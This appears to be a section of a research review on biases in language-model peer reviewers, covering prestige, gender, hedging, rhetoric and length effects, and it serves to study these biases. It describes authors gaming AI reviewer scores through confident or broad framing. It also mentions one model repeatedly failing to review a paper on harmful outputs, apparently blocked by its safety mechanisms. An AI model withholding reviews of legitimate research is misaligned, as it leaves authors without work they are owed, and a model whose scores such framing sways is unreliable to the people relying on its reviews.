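*Justice in Judgment*, which appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, covers more papers and models. Its researchers took 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them rejected, and inserted one author's name and institution between the title and the abstract. They used 16 institutions, eight ranked highly, including MIT and Tsinghua University, and eight ranked lower, including Savannah State University and the University of Lagos.

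Each institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so each paper allowed 256 comparisons between a famous and a little-known institution. For rejected papers, the table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each side scored higher. The results for accepted papers were similar.

| Model | Famous higher | Little-known higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9 | 7.6 | 65.4 |
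| QwQ 32B | 21.9 | 9.7 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.6 | 6.9 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 15.3 | 10.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral Small | 14.3 | 4.4 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14.0 | 10.7 | 75.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8 | 1.8 | 92.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 2.8 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0 | 0.9 | 95.1 |

All nine models favored the famous institutions, but most comparisons were ties. The study does not report the average difference in points. If most of the differences were one point, as in nearly all of its printed examples, a famous name raised the average score by about 0.2 points out of ten for Gemini and 0.03 for Llama 3.1 70B.

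The authors' names matched the country of the institution, so a lower score for the University of Lagos could be a reaction to Nigeria or to a Nigerian name. Country and name cannot explain the difference between MIT and Savannah State, because both versions used the same American names. GPT-4o Mini scored the MIT version higher on 51 papers and the Savannah State version higher on 13. For QwQ 32B, the figures were 72 and 22.

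The researchers also compared accept/reject decisions with and without the author line. When the line named a little-known institution, Gemini rejected 17.5% of the papers it had accepted without the line and accepted 10.3% of those it had rejected. With a famous institution, the figures were 10.3% and 16.7%. For the two DeepSeek models, naming even a famous institution changed more acceptances to rejections than rejections to acceptances. Adding any author line affected these models' decisions more than which institution it named.

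### Soft ratings

A model can print the same score for both versions of a paper and still favor one of them. Before it prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. *Justice in Judgment* calls the most probable score the hard rating. The soft rating is the average of all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a score of 6 and 30% to a score of 7 when a paper has MIT on its title page. When the title page instead names the University of Gondar, in Ethiopia, the probabilities are 85% and 15%. The hard rating is 6 both times, but the soft rating drops from 6.30 to 6.15.

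The researchers had the models always choose the most probable score, but in ordinary use, where chance plays a part, the MIT version would receive a 7 in 30% of runs and the Gondar version in 15%.

The researchers could calculate soft ratings for seven of the nine models, and all seven favored the famous institutions. On accepted papers, Ministral 8B gave the famous institution the higher hard rating in 4.3% of comparisons and the higher soft rating in 68.6%. The researchers say the soft ratings show a much stronger hidden bias, and suggest that alignment (the later training that teaches a model acceptable behavior) may hide the preference without removing it.

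The soft ratings show that the preference extends to many more papers, but not that it is stronger. A soft rating has two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 is enough to break a tie. Little-known institutions also won more often on the soft ratings, 26.6% of the time compared with 1.5% on the hard ones. The ratio of wins to losses for famous institutions was 2.9 on the hard ratings and 2.6 on the soft ones.

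Rounding alone could also explain the difference, without alignment training, because a small preference disappears when a model rounds its score to a whole number. Comparing the same model before and after that training would test the researchers' suggestion.

### Gender, seniority and publication record

The same study found no consistent preference for men or women. QwQ 32B favored women at MIT, scoring them higher in 18 to 19% of comparisons and men higher in 12%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite favored men at the University of Gondar on papers ICLR had rejected, scoring them higher in 19.0% of comparisons and women higher in 13.3%. Llama 3.1 70B gave men and women the same score in at least 95% of comparisons. In Howell and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini's editor scores were 0.2 points lower for women on a 100-point scale, and gender had no overall effect on rejection.

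Signs of professional success had clearer effects. In one test, the author was either an undergraduate or a senior scientist who leads a research group. In another, the author had either 0 or 100 publications at leading venues. The table gives the percentage of papers on which each version scored higher. The ranges cover accepted and rejected papers at both kinds of institution.

| Model | Senior scientist higher | Undergraduate higher | 100 publications higher | No publications higher |
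|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 40–48 | 2–6 | 24–33 | 2–11 |
| Mistral Small | 22–44 | 0–3 | 32–43 | 0–3 |
| QwQ 32B | 27–32 | 5–8 | 38–52 | 2–5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14–32 | 3–6 | 35–52 | 0–2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2–10 | 0–2 | 18–21 | 0–2 |

The text of the study overstates the result in claiming that every model favored the author with 100 publications in at least 20 to 50% of comparisons. The study's figures for Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are only 6 to 14%.

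These effects are larger than most affiliation effects, but the information is also much more explicit. A title page does not normally show that its author has 100 publications at leading venues or is an undergraduate.

### Famous economists

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of real names on language-model reviews. In its first experiment, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and LLaMA 3.3 70B evaluated 1,220 anonymous economics papers, including 120 machine-written ones. All four models gave higher average scores to papers from higher-ranked journals, so their scores contained some information about quality.

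The second experiment used 27 versions of each of 330 published papers, or 8,910 versions in total. For each paper, one version was anonymous, six named only a university, and 20 named only an author. Ten of the author names belonged to leading economists, five men and five women, and the other ten were random. The models rated each version once on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

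GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the name of a leading male economist than when they were anonymous. That gap is larger than the one between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51 to 75. Gemma and LLaMA also favored leading economists of both sexes, but Claude did not. Random names had no significant effect.

The three models that favored leading economists gave a smaller bonus to the women than to the men. This may not be a gender effect, because the women may be less famous, and random female names carried no penalty.

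All four models rated papers from MIT and Harvard higher than anonymous ones, and all except Claude did the same for the London School of Economics. Gemma penalized three universities outside the United States and Britain: Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Chulalongkorn University in Thailand and the University of Cape Town. Claude penalized Chulalongkorn in particular.

Howell and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini. A leading economist's name raised the score it gave a paper by about 8% of the available range, while replacing a little-known university with Harvard or Stanford raised it by less than 1%. The papers and prompts differed, so this comparison is rough. But an audit that uses only invented names will miss any advantage that well-known people have.

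### An audit that found no effect

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two models that can read figures as well as text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, each with no author information, with a top-ranked institution and with an invented small one. Each condition ran three times. The average scores out of ten were:

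| Model | No author information | Top-ranked institution | Invented institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi also checked whether a famous affiliation made the models less critical. He inserted 145 errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results, into 55 of the papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors under an ordinary reviewing prompt, and affiliation did not significantly change the detection rate.

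These results are good evidence that neither model has a large affiliation bias under these conditions. They are weaker evidence against a small one, because the models' scores hardly changed for anything else either. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8, while both models scored every group of papers between 7.0 and 7.2 when given only the text.

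The small institutions were also invented, so the models had no training data about them. Alharbi therefore tested the effect of an unfamiliar name rather than the effect of a real institution's low status.

An earlier study of medical abstracts, *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model* (von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024), falls between these results. It used ChatGPT, and *Justice in Judgment* cites it as an example of effects that are sometimes small but statistically detectable. The newest models in the affiliation tests described so far are Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, which Wang and colleagues found to be sensitive to prestige when the instructions mentioned it. Nobody has yet shown whether models released in 2026 react to an ordinary title page.

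### Where the preference may come from

The usual explanation is that models learn to associate famous universities with success from their training text, where these universities appear alongside prizes, large grants and highly cited papers. When a model reads "Stanford", it may assign more probability to praise and high scores. A similar effect occurs outside peer review. Germani and Spitale found that models evaluate texts differently when told the source, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*.

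Some of the text that QwQ 32B generated before scoring supports this explanation. For one paper it wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign" (CMU is Carnegie Mellon University). For another, it said that Savannah State was perhaps not a top institution and that this should not affect the review, then gave the paper a 7, compared with an 8 under Tsinghua's name. For a third, it made almost the same remark about Savannah State but gave that version the higher score. Such remarks show that the model used the affiliation in its text, but they do not reliably predict the score.

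To look for these associations directly, Howell and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 academic CVs in mid-2025 for the names, fields and universities in their audit. The invented academics at Harvard and Stanford averaged 39 publications, compared with 15 for those at Bridgewater and Stanislaus. Academics at the famous universities were also far more likely to have tenure, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

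This experiment is only indirect evidence about reviewing, because GPT-4.1-nano did not review the papers. Its instructions also stated each university's prestige and each person's gender and race, and called for a realistic and consistent career. The results therefore show what the model produces when told someone's status, which a reviewer would have to infer from a name.

The CVs also raise a problem for the explanation, because they suggest that an association can exist without influencing a review. Women's CVs had fewer publications than men's (25 compared with 30), and 31% of the women had tenure, compared with 55% of the men, yet gender barely affected the review scores.

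Howell and colleagues suggest that alignment training reduces reactions to gender and race but does not target institutional prestige. This would explain the difference, but none of these studies tested it by comparing models with and without such training.

### Is affiliation fair evidence of quality?

One defense of these models is that affiliation predicts quality. If papers from one university are better on average, a reviewer who is unsure about a paper can make a more accurate guess by considering where it came from. A simple formula describes this:

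estimate = (1 − w) × impression from reading + w × average for the institution

The weight w should be larger when the reviewer reads less accurately. Suppose a paper seems to deserve a 6, and papers from a famous university average 5.5 while those from a little-known one average 4.5. With w = 0.5, the estimate is 5.75 if the paper comes from the famous university and 5.25 if it comes from the little-known one. With w = 0.2, the estimates are 5.9 and 5.7.

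Howell and colleagues reply that the papers in their experiment were identical, so the affiliation carried no information about the work. That is true because they assigned the universities themselves, but the model could not know this, and a reviewer following the formula would also score the two versions differently. Experiments with identical papers prove that the affiliation changes the score, but not whether it makes scores more or less accurate for real submissions.

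A better objection to the defense is that the average quality of a university's other papers does not show whether this one is sound. An excellent paper from Bridgewater would lose points for papers its author did not write. Another objection is that the affiliation counts twice if an editor also considers it when making the decision.

The models do not seem to follow the formula either. A reviewer that reads inaccurately should rely more on affiliation, but the two models in Alharbi's audit missed most of the errors and still ignored affiliation. The CVs also suggest that a model can be wrong about institutions, as with tenure, and relying on wrong averages can make its estimates worse.

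A more direct test would be to have a model score real submissions with and without their true affiliations, then check which scores better match an independent assessment of quality. None of these studies did this. Even if showing affiliations made the scores more accurate on average, a journal could still refuse to show them because it considers that unfair to authors at less famous institutions.

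Howell and colleagues also consider whether an editor with limited space could reasonably favor a laboratory likely to produce stronger work. They note that their model judged each paper separately and had no limit on how many it could accept, so competition for space cannot explain the lower scores.

### Comparison with human reviewers

The largest effect in human reviewers that these studies cite comes from a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues summarize. Huber and colleagues invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher. Of those who saw only the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection. The share rose to 48.2% when the paper was anonymous and 65.4% when it carried only the junior author's name.

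A Nobel laureate's name lowered the human reviewers' rejection rate by 26 percentage points, while GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate was only about 2 points lower for papers from Harvard and Stanford than for anonymous ones. This does not show that the model is less biased, because a Nobel laureate's name is a much stronger signal than a university's, and the papers also differed. The human reviewers judged a single unpublished paper that might have needed substantial revision. The PNAS papers the model judged had already been accepted, so it had little reason to reject them under any name.

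People can also react weakly to institutions. The Publication Plan's *Is abstract peer review affected by institutional and geographical bias?* (2021) describes an experiment in which Mathias Nielsen and colleagues varied the authors' country and institution on scientific abstracts. The title of their paper reports only "weak evidence" of status bias. Howell and colleagues and Pataranutaporn and colleagues both say their results cannot show whether models are more or less biased than people. To find out, researchers would have to give models and people the same manuscripts, with the same names and affiliations.

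## Do they reward confident, polished and positive writing?

LLM reviewers score cautious papers lower than confident ones that report the same results. Polished English matters much less. In an experiment with 504 papers, none of six models gave significantly different overall scores to native-sounding and non-native-sounding versions. Papers about risks and biases have also scored low, but the evidence linking the low scores to the subject matter is only correlational.

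### Native-sounding and non-native-sounding English

The 504 papers come from the October 2026 experiment in which Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite submissions to ICLR 2026. The non-native-sounding versions use a narrower vocabulary, repeat the same academic phrases more often and vary their sentence structure less, but they contain no deliberate mistakes. For example, one native-sounding passage calls a task "no straightforward matter", while its counterpart calls it "difficult".

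The table shows the percentage of papers on which each version got the higher overall score.

| Reviewer | Native-sounding higher | Non-native-sounding higher | Same score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 69 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 | 24 | 19 | 57 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL | 19 | 17 | 63 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.7 | 37 | 34 | 29 | 0.46 |

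Five of the six models leaned toward the native-sounding versions, but no difference was significant. GPT-5.5's decisions were less even than its scores. It accepted only the native-sounding version of 6.2% of the papers (about 31) and only the non-native-sounding version of 3.0% (about 15). A sign test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence because six models were tested.

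The models also graded soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4. Four of them gave the native-sounding version the higher clarity grade 1.3 to 2.1 times as often as they gave it to the other version, while the other grades hardly changed. An unbiased reviewer should grade this way, since clarity is the only one of the four criteria that concerns the writing.

However, the two versions were fairly similar. On a standard measure of lexical diversity, the native-sounding versions scored 63.9, the originals 60.8 and the non-native-sounding versions 58.0. All of them were grammatical, so the experiment can't show how the models treat papers with frequent errors. People may react to smaller differences. A 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same content lower when it is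 written in non-native-like English.

### Confident and hedged versions

Expressed confidence had a much clearer effect. Claude Opus 5 wrote one version of each paper with few hedges and more boosters (words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates"), and another with many hedges and few boosters. All six models preferred the confident versions. The last two columns of the table show decision flips.

| Reviewer | Confident higher (%) | Hedged higher (%) | Preference ratio | Only confident version accepted (%) | Only hedged version accepted (%) |
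|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 1.3 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 36 | 10 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55 | 19 | 2.9 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

If a conference had based its decisions on Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores alone, its acceptance rate would have been 18 percentage points lower for the hedged versions than for the confident ones. The average scores differed by only 0.41 points on a ten-point scale, but this changed many decisions because the averages, 4.6 for confident versions and 4.2 for hedged ones, fall on either side of the 4.5 acceptance threshold. Gemma 3, a lenient reviewer, had a larger average difference of 0.51 points, but almost none of its decisions changed.

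The preference for confident writing does not depend on the quality of the paper. It was significant among both accepted and rejected papers for every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash, for which it was significant only among accepted papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared two versions of each of 126 papers, one native-sounding but hedged and the other non-native-sounding but confident. Confidence outweighed polish for all six models, which more often preferred the confident version, four of them significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher on 24% of the papers and lower on 4%.

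A conference that chose its LLM reviewer by agreement with human reviewers would have picked Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the strongest preference for confident writing. On the original papers, the model's scores were closer to the human average than a typical human reviewer's were (0.882 compared with 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### A penalty for hedging more than a reward for confidence

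The models' average scores for the original papers help show whether confidence raised scores or hedging lowered them. Comparing the two rewrites only with each other does not show this.

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
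| Qwen3-VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models scored the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them significantly lower. Much of the effect is therefore a penalty for hedging.

The hedged versions also differed far more from the originals than the confident versions did. They contained about nine times as many hedges, or one every 74 words, while the originals had so few that there was little to remove in the confident versions. An author who writes like a typical ICLR author therefore has little to gain by sounding more confident, but one who hedges heavily may lose points.

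The drop from the originals probably overstates the penalty, because rewriting itself seems to have lowered some scores. Still, the pattern matches Wang and colleagues' earlier test of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, in which cautious claims lowered scores but bold claims did not raise them.

### Separating hedges from boosters

The confident and hedged versions differ in both hedges and boosters, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed one kind of word at a time. A program edited the rewritten papers by fixed rules, using word lists, and left the other text unchanged. Three models then reviewed all 504 papers again. Each cell gives the percentage of papers on which the edited version scored higher, then the percentage on which it scored lower. Asterisks mark significant differences.

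| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove added boosters from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23* | 28 / 31 |
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23* | 6 / 39* | 26 / 40* |
| Add boosters to the hedged version | 7 / 21* | 12 / 23* | 22 / 37* |

Adding hedges lowered the scores that all three models gave, even though the boosters remained. The edited versions had 7.0 hedges per 1,000 words, about half as many as the fully hedged versions, yet the unedited confident versions beat them about as often as they beat the fully hedged ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, preferred the unedited confident version on 39% of the papers in this comparison and on 40% in the main one.

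The third edit complicates this seemingly strong evidence that hedges alone explain the effect. Adding boosters to the hedged papers lowered the scores, although it should have raised them if the models rewarded boosters. Boosters and hedges may clash when they appear close together. Or inserting words by rule may produce awkward sentences, which the models penalize. The second explanation would also account for some of the penalty for added hedges. Inserting a similar number of neutral words would have shown how much.

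Removing boosters avoids most of that problem, and it made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Boosters therefore seem to matter less than hedges.

All six models also raised the confident versions' grades for soundness, significance and evidence more often than they lowered them. Three models graded the confident versions as clearer too: GPT-5.5 by a ratio of 2.1, GLM-4.7 by 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10. Another model, Gemma 4, sorted the positive and negative remarks in the reviews by topic. Reviews of the confident versions were more favorable about methodology, theory and contribution.

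### Evidence, novelty and scope

Authors can also make a paper more persuasive by choosing what to emphasize. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) compared six such choices. The study used 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper 12 times, changing one of the six choices in one direction each time, which produced 2,880 rewrites.

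Five models reviewed the results: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the average change in overall score from the original paper, across both rewriters, all five reviewers and two review prompts.

| Feature | Positive version | Negative version | Change, positive | Change, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | stresses the reported comparisons | plays down the advantage over other methods | +0.289 | −0.303 |
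| Novelty stance | asserts claims and novelty firmly | states them cautiously | +0.187 | −0.353 |
| Scope | frames the findings broadly | ties them to the settings tested | +0.136 | −0.289 |
| Contributions | announces them explicitly | works them into the narrative | +0.192 | +0.049 |
| Technical register | formal and explicit | plainer | +0.142 | +0.034 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | sophisticated | simple | +0.017 | +0.006 |

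The difference between the positive and negative versions is 0.59 points for evidence framing, 0.54 for novelty stance, just over 0.4 for scope and 0.01 for vocabulary and syntax. Sophisticated vocabulary barely affected scores. This result, from different reviewers and rewriters, supports the finding on native-sounding English.

For novelty and scope, as for hedging, cautious wording lowered scores about twice as much as bold wording raised them. Positive framing of the evidence raised scores about as much as negative framing lowered them. These changes could affect acceptance. The share of reviews scoring 6 or more was higher for the positive version than for the negative one, by 13 percentage points for evidence framing, 12 for novelty stance and 9 for scope.

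Novelty stance and evidence framing changed the contribution and soundness grades more than the presentation grade, so they affected how the models judged the research itself, not only its presentation.

The averages combine results that differ widely between models. Under the ordinary prompt, stressing the evidence added 0.32 points when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the paper and 0.08 when GPT-5.5 did. When reviewing Claude Opus 4.8's versions, GPT-5 mini raised its score by 0.67 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its by 0.04.

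Claude Sonnet 5 often scored both the positive and the negative rewrite below the original. It gave the original papers an average of 5.20, GPT-5.5's versions that stressed the evidence 4.89, and those that played it down 4.76. The positive version still scored higher than the negative one, but using GPT-5.5 to stress the evidence lowered the average score by 0.31 points. Li and colleagues also combined the six positive changes and repeated the rewriting, and the gains depended heavily on the rewriter.

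### Why low scores rose and high scores fell

The effect of rewriting also seemed to depend on the original score. Under the ordinary prompt, stressing the evidence raised scores by an average of 1.05 points for papers that a model had first scored 1 to 3, and lowered them by 0.19 points for papers first scored 8 to 10. Much of this pattern could arise even if rhetoric had no effect, so it may not show that rhetoric helps weak papers and harms strong ones.

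A model's score is partly chance. Papers with very low scores include many that had an unlucky review, and a second review will on average be kinder to them even if nobody changes a word. Papers with very high scores tend to fall for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In a simple model,

expected second score = m + r × (first score − m)

where m is the average score of all papers and r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between papers. Suppose m is 6 and r is 0.75. A paper that first received a 3 can then expect 3.75 in its second review, and one that received a 9 can expect 8.25. The ends of the scale add to the effect, since a paper with a score of 1 can't fall and one with a 10 can't rise.

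If regression to the mean is the cause, scores for the negative versions of low-scored papers should also rise, and they did. The table shows GPT-5 mini's average score changes for papers that GPT-5.5 rewrote, across all six features.

| GPT-5 mini's score for the original | Change, positive versions | Change, negative versions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | +0.67 | +0.49 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.37 | +0.17 |
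| 8 to 10 | −0.76 | −1.24 |

Another sign is that the pattern largely disappears when the papers are grouped by human score. A paper's human score does not depend on chance variation in the model's first review, so this grouping does not select papers that the model first scored too low by chance. If rhetoric helped weak papers most, the papers with the lowest human scores should have gained most, but they did not do so consistently.

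Li and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean and the limits of the scale may explain part of the pattern. They could have measured the regression by reviewing each original twice, using the first score to group the papers and the second to calculate the change. The comparison between positive and negative versions is more reliable because both start from the same original score. The positive versions score higher in every row of the table.

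### Papers about risks, biases and limitations

A paper can also sound negative because of its subject. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which DeepSeek-R1 played three reviewers, an area chair and the authors who replied to the reviewers. The submissions included 100 human-written papers from ICLR. A paper needed an average score of 6 to be accepted. If it scored lower and its source files were available, DeepSeek-V3 revised it based on the reviews and resubmitted it.

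After five rounds of revision, 5% of the human-written papers had still not reached the threshold. The researchers noticed that low-scoring human papers disproportionately discussed biases, risks, adversarial attacks or limitations. When they counted negative keywords in the abstracts, human papers with more of them had received lower scores. They conclude that LLM reviewers are biased against critical statements.

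This evidence is only a correlation, because nobody in this study rewrote the same paper with a more positive or negative framing. Papers about risks may be weaker than other papers, or they may more often report a problem without offering a new method to solve it. A model that rewards new methods would give such papers lower scores whatever their tone.

The simulation also included machine-written papers, and among those the correlation was reversed, so more negative keywords went with higher scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the machine-written papers framed the same topics more positively. That could be right, but the papers also differed in other ways. For example, the system that wrote them predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments.

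The study's measure of tone doesn't clearly support this explanation either. Among the human papers, those with more negative keywords tended to have higher sentiment polarity. If higher polarity means a more positive tone, as it usually does, the low-scoring abstracts were not the most negatively framed.

ICLR's human reviewers had given the papers that the model kept rejecting about 5 out of 10, and ICLR had accepted one of them in 2024. But 5 is a middling score, so the model and the human reviewers may not have disagreed much about the others in this small group.

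LLM reviewers may also penalize authors for openly discussing their paper's weaknesses. Li and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ye and colleagues, which found that LLM reviewers overemphasize limitations stated in the manuscript. If a model repeats those limitations as criticisms and lowers its score, a paper with the same weaknesses but no limitations section may do better.

If a paper states that its method fails on long documents, a reviewer may reasonably lower its score. The lower score is unfair when another paper has the same flaw but doesn't mention it, and the reviewer should have found it unaided. A good test would therefore use limitations that a careful reader could see in the results, and compare versions of a paper with and without a paragraph stating them. *LLM-REVal* does not include such a test.

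Some papers about risks may not get a review. In the rhetoric experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repeatedly failed to return valid reviews for versions of one paper, which is about making language models produce harmful responses and quotes dangerous instructions and answers. Li and colleagues think the model's safety mechanisms may have intervened, although their records do not prove it.

### Can a cautious claim deserve a lower score?

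One objection to calling any of this a bias is that hedges are informative. Authors know things about their experiments that they don't report, such as how many runs failed, and an author with doubts is more likely to write "may". If hedged papers rest on weaker evidence on average, a reviewer who trusts confident papers slightly more will be right more often than one who ignores tone. None of these studies tested whether hedged papers have weaker evidence.

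The rewriting experiments answer part of this objection. A model set the tone after the authors had finished their work, so the tone carried no information about hidden doubts, yet it still changed the scores. As with affiliation, this does not prove that tone makes scores less accurate for real submissions.

The instructions weaken the objection further. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the models to judge only the content of the paper and not to infer missing details. A model that follows this has no reason to guess at unreported runs from the author's tone. The researchers also told the models to lower their scores for unconvincing sections, which might have led them to penalize hedging. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference was nearly as strong when shorter prompts left out both instructions. On the same 126 papers, the ratio was 9.0 with the standard prompt and 8.8 and 7.4 with the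 shorter ones.

All six models tended to give the confident version a higher evidence grade, which is even harder to defend. In this experiment, the evidence grade is meant to reflect how convincingly a paper's experiments support its claims. Stronger claims need more support, so with the same experiments, the confident version should get the same grade or a lower one.

Some rewrites arguably changed the content as well as the tone. In one hedged passage, "We therefore evaluate" became "We therefore attempt to assess", and a reviewer may reasonably give less credit for an attempted check than for a completed one. A fairer test would hedge only the interpretation of the results, not the description of the work.

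The rhetoric experiment is weaker on this point. A program checked that citations, labels, equations, code and links to figures survived the rewriting. The rewriting models could still change captions, tables and the discussion of results, and only their instructions required them to preserve the reported values and findings. Li and colleagues chose this design to allow changes throughout the paper, so the evidence was not strictly the same in both versions.

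The objection is also stronger for some features than for others. Stressing the reported comparisons can help a reviewer notice a result it would otherwise have missed, and a higher score is then legitimate. A narrower scope may deserve a lower contribution grade, because a finding about three datasets is worth less than one about all datasets. But if the authors tested only three datasets, the narrow claim is accurate, and a reviewer that prefers the broad claim is rewarding something the paper has not shown.

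Confident writing may stop being a sign of good evidence, even if it is one now. Authors can have a model remove the hedges from a paper in minutes, which is much easier than moving to a more famous university. Once many do so, the papers that still have hedges will be those whose authors chose to keep them, whether or not their results are weaker.

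## Do longer papers and larger appendices score higher?

Authors can also easily change a paper's length. In several studies, language models gave higher scores to longer papers or abstracts, but none shows that length itself caused the difference. Much of what recent models criticize is in the appendix, but nobody has measured how this affects the score.

### Longer answers in chatbot comparisons

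The suspicion that models reward length comes from tests of chatbots. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test, GPT-4 Turbo compared a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The chatbot's win rate was the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked chatbots to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates (in percent):

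| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original win rate | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, original win rate | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The length-controlled figures come from a regression, which in simplified form is

probability of winning = logistic(model + φ × length difference + instruction)

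The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The "model" term measures how much better the chatbot is than the baseline, and the "instruction" term accounts for tasks that suit one of them better. The length difference is the chatbot's answer length minus the baseline's, rescaled so that a huge difference counts little more than a large one. φ measures the judge's preference for length. After estimating all the terms, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate to predict how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long.

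Suppose the model term is −0.2, φ is 0.8, the rescaled length difference is 0.76, and the instruction makes no difference. The chatbot then wins 60% of the time. It would win only 45% if the answers were equally long, so its lead comes from its longer answers.

The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. But length still affected scores. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the answer length requested.

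These results are dated, because newer models have replaced the judges. The task was also different, since a chatbot judge compares a long answer with a short one, while an LLM reviewer normally scores one paper at a time.

### Longer and more complex abstracts

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, looked for a similar pattern in research assessment, using 99,277 articles from the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the British government's assessment of university research. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini scored each article from its title and abstract alone, and the researchers averaged the models' scores. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between these averages and features of the abstracts in 34 fields.

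ChatGPT gave longer abstracts significantly higher scores in 22 fields and significantly lower ones in seven. The correlation between abstract length and ChatGPT's score was 0.22 in history and 0.21 in philosophy, but −0.19 in biological sciences and −0.31 in clinical medicine. The human experts' scores went up with abstract length in three fields and down in 12.

The negative correlations show that ChatGPT does not always score longer text higher. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that medicine differs because its journals often require structured abstracts with strict word limits.

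Linguistic complexity had a more consistent relationship with the scores. The main measure was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

More complex abstracts got significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 fields and lower ones in one. For the experts, the figures were nine and six. Some of the correlations were:

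| Field | ChatGPT | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Engineering | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Chemistry | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Biological sciences | 0.11 | 0.01 |

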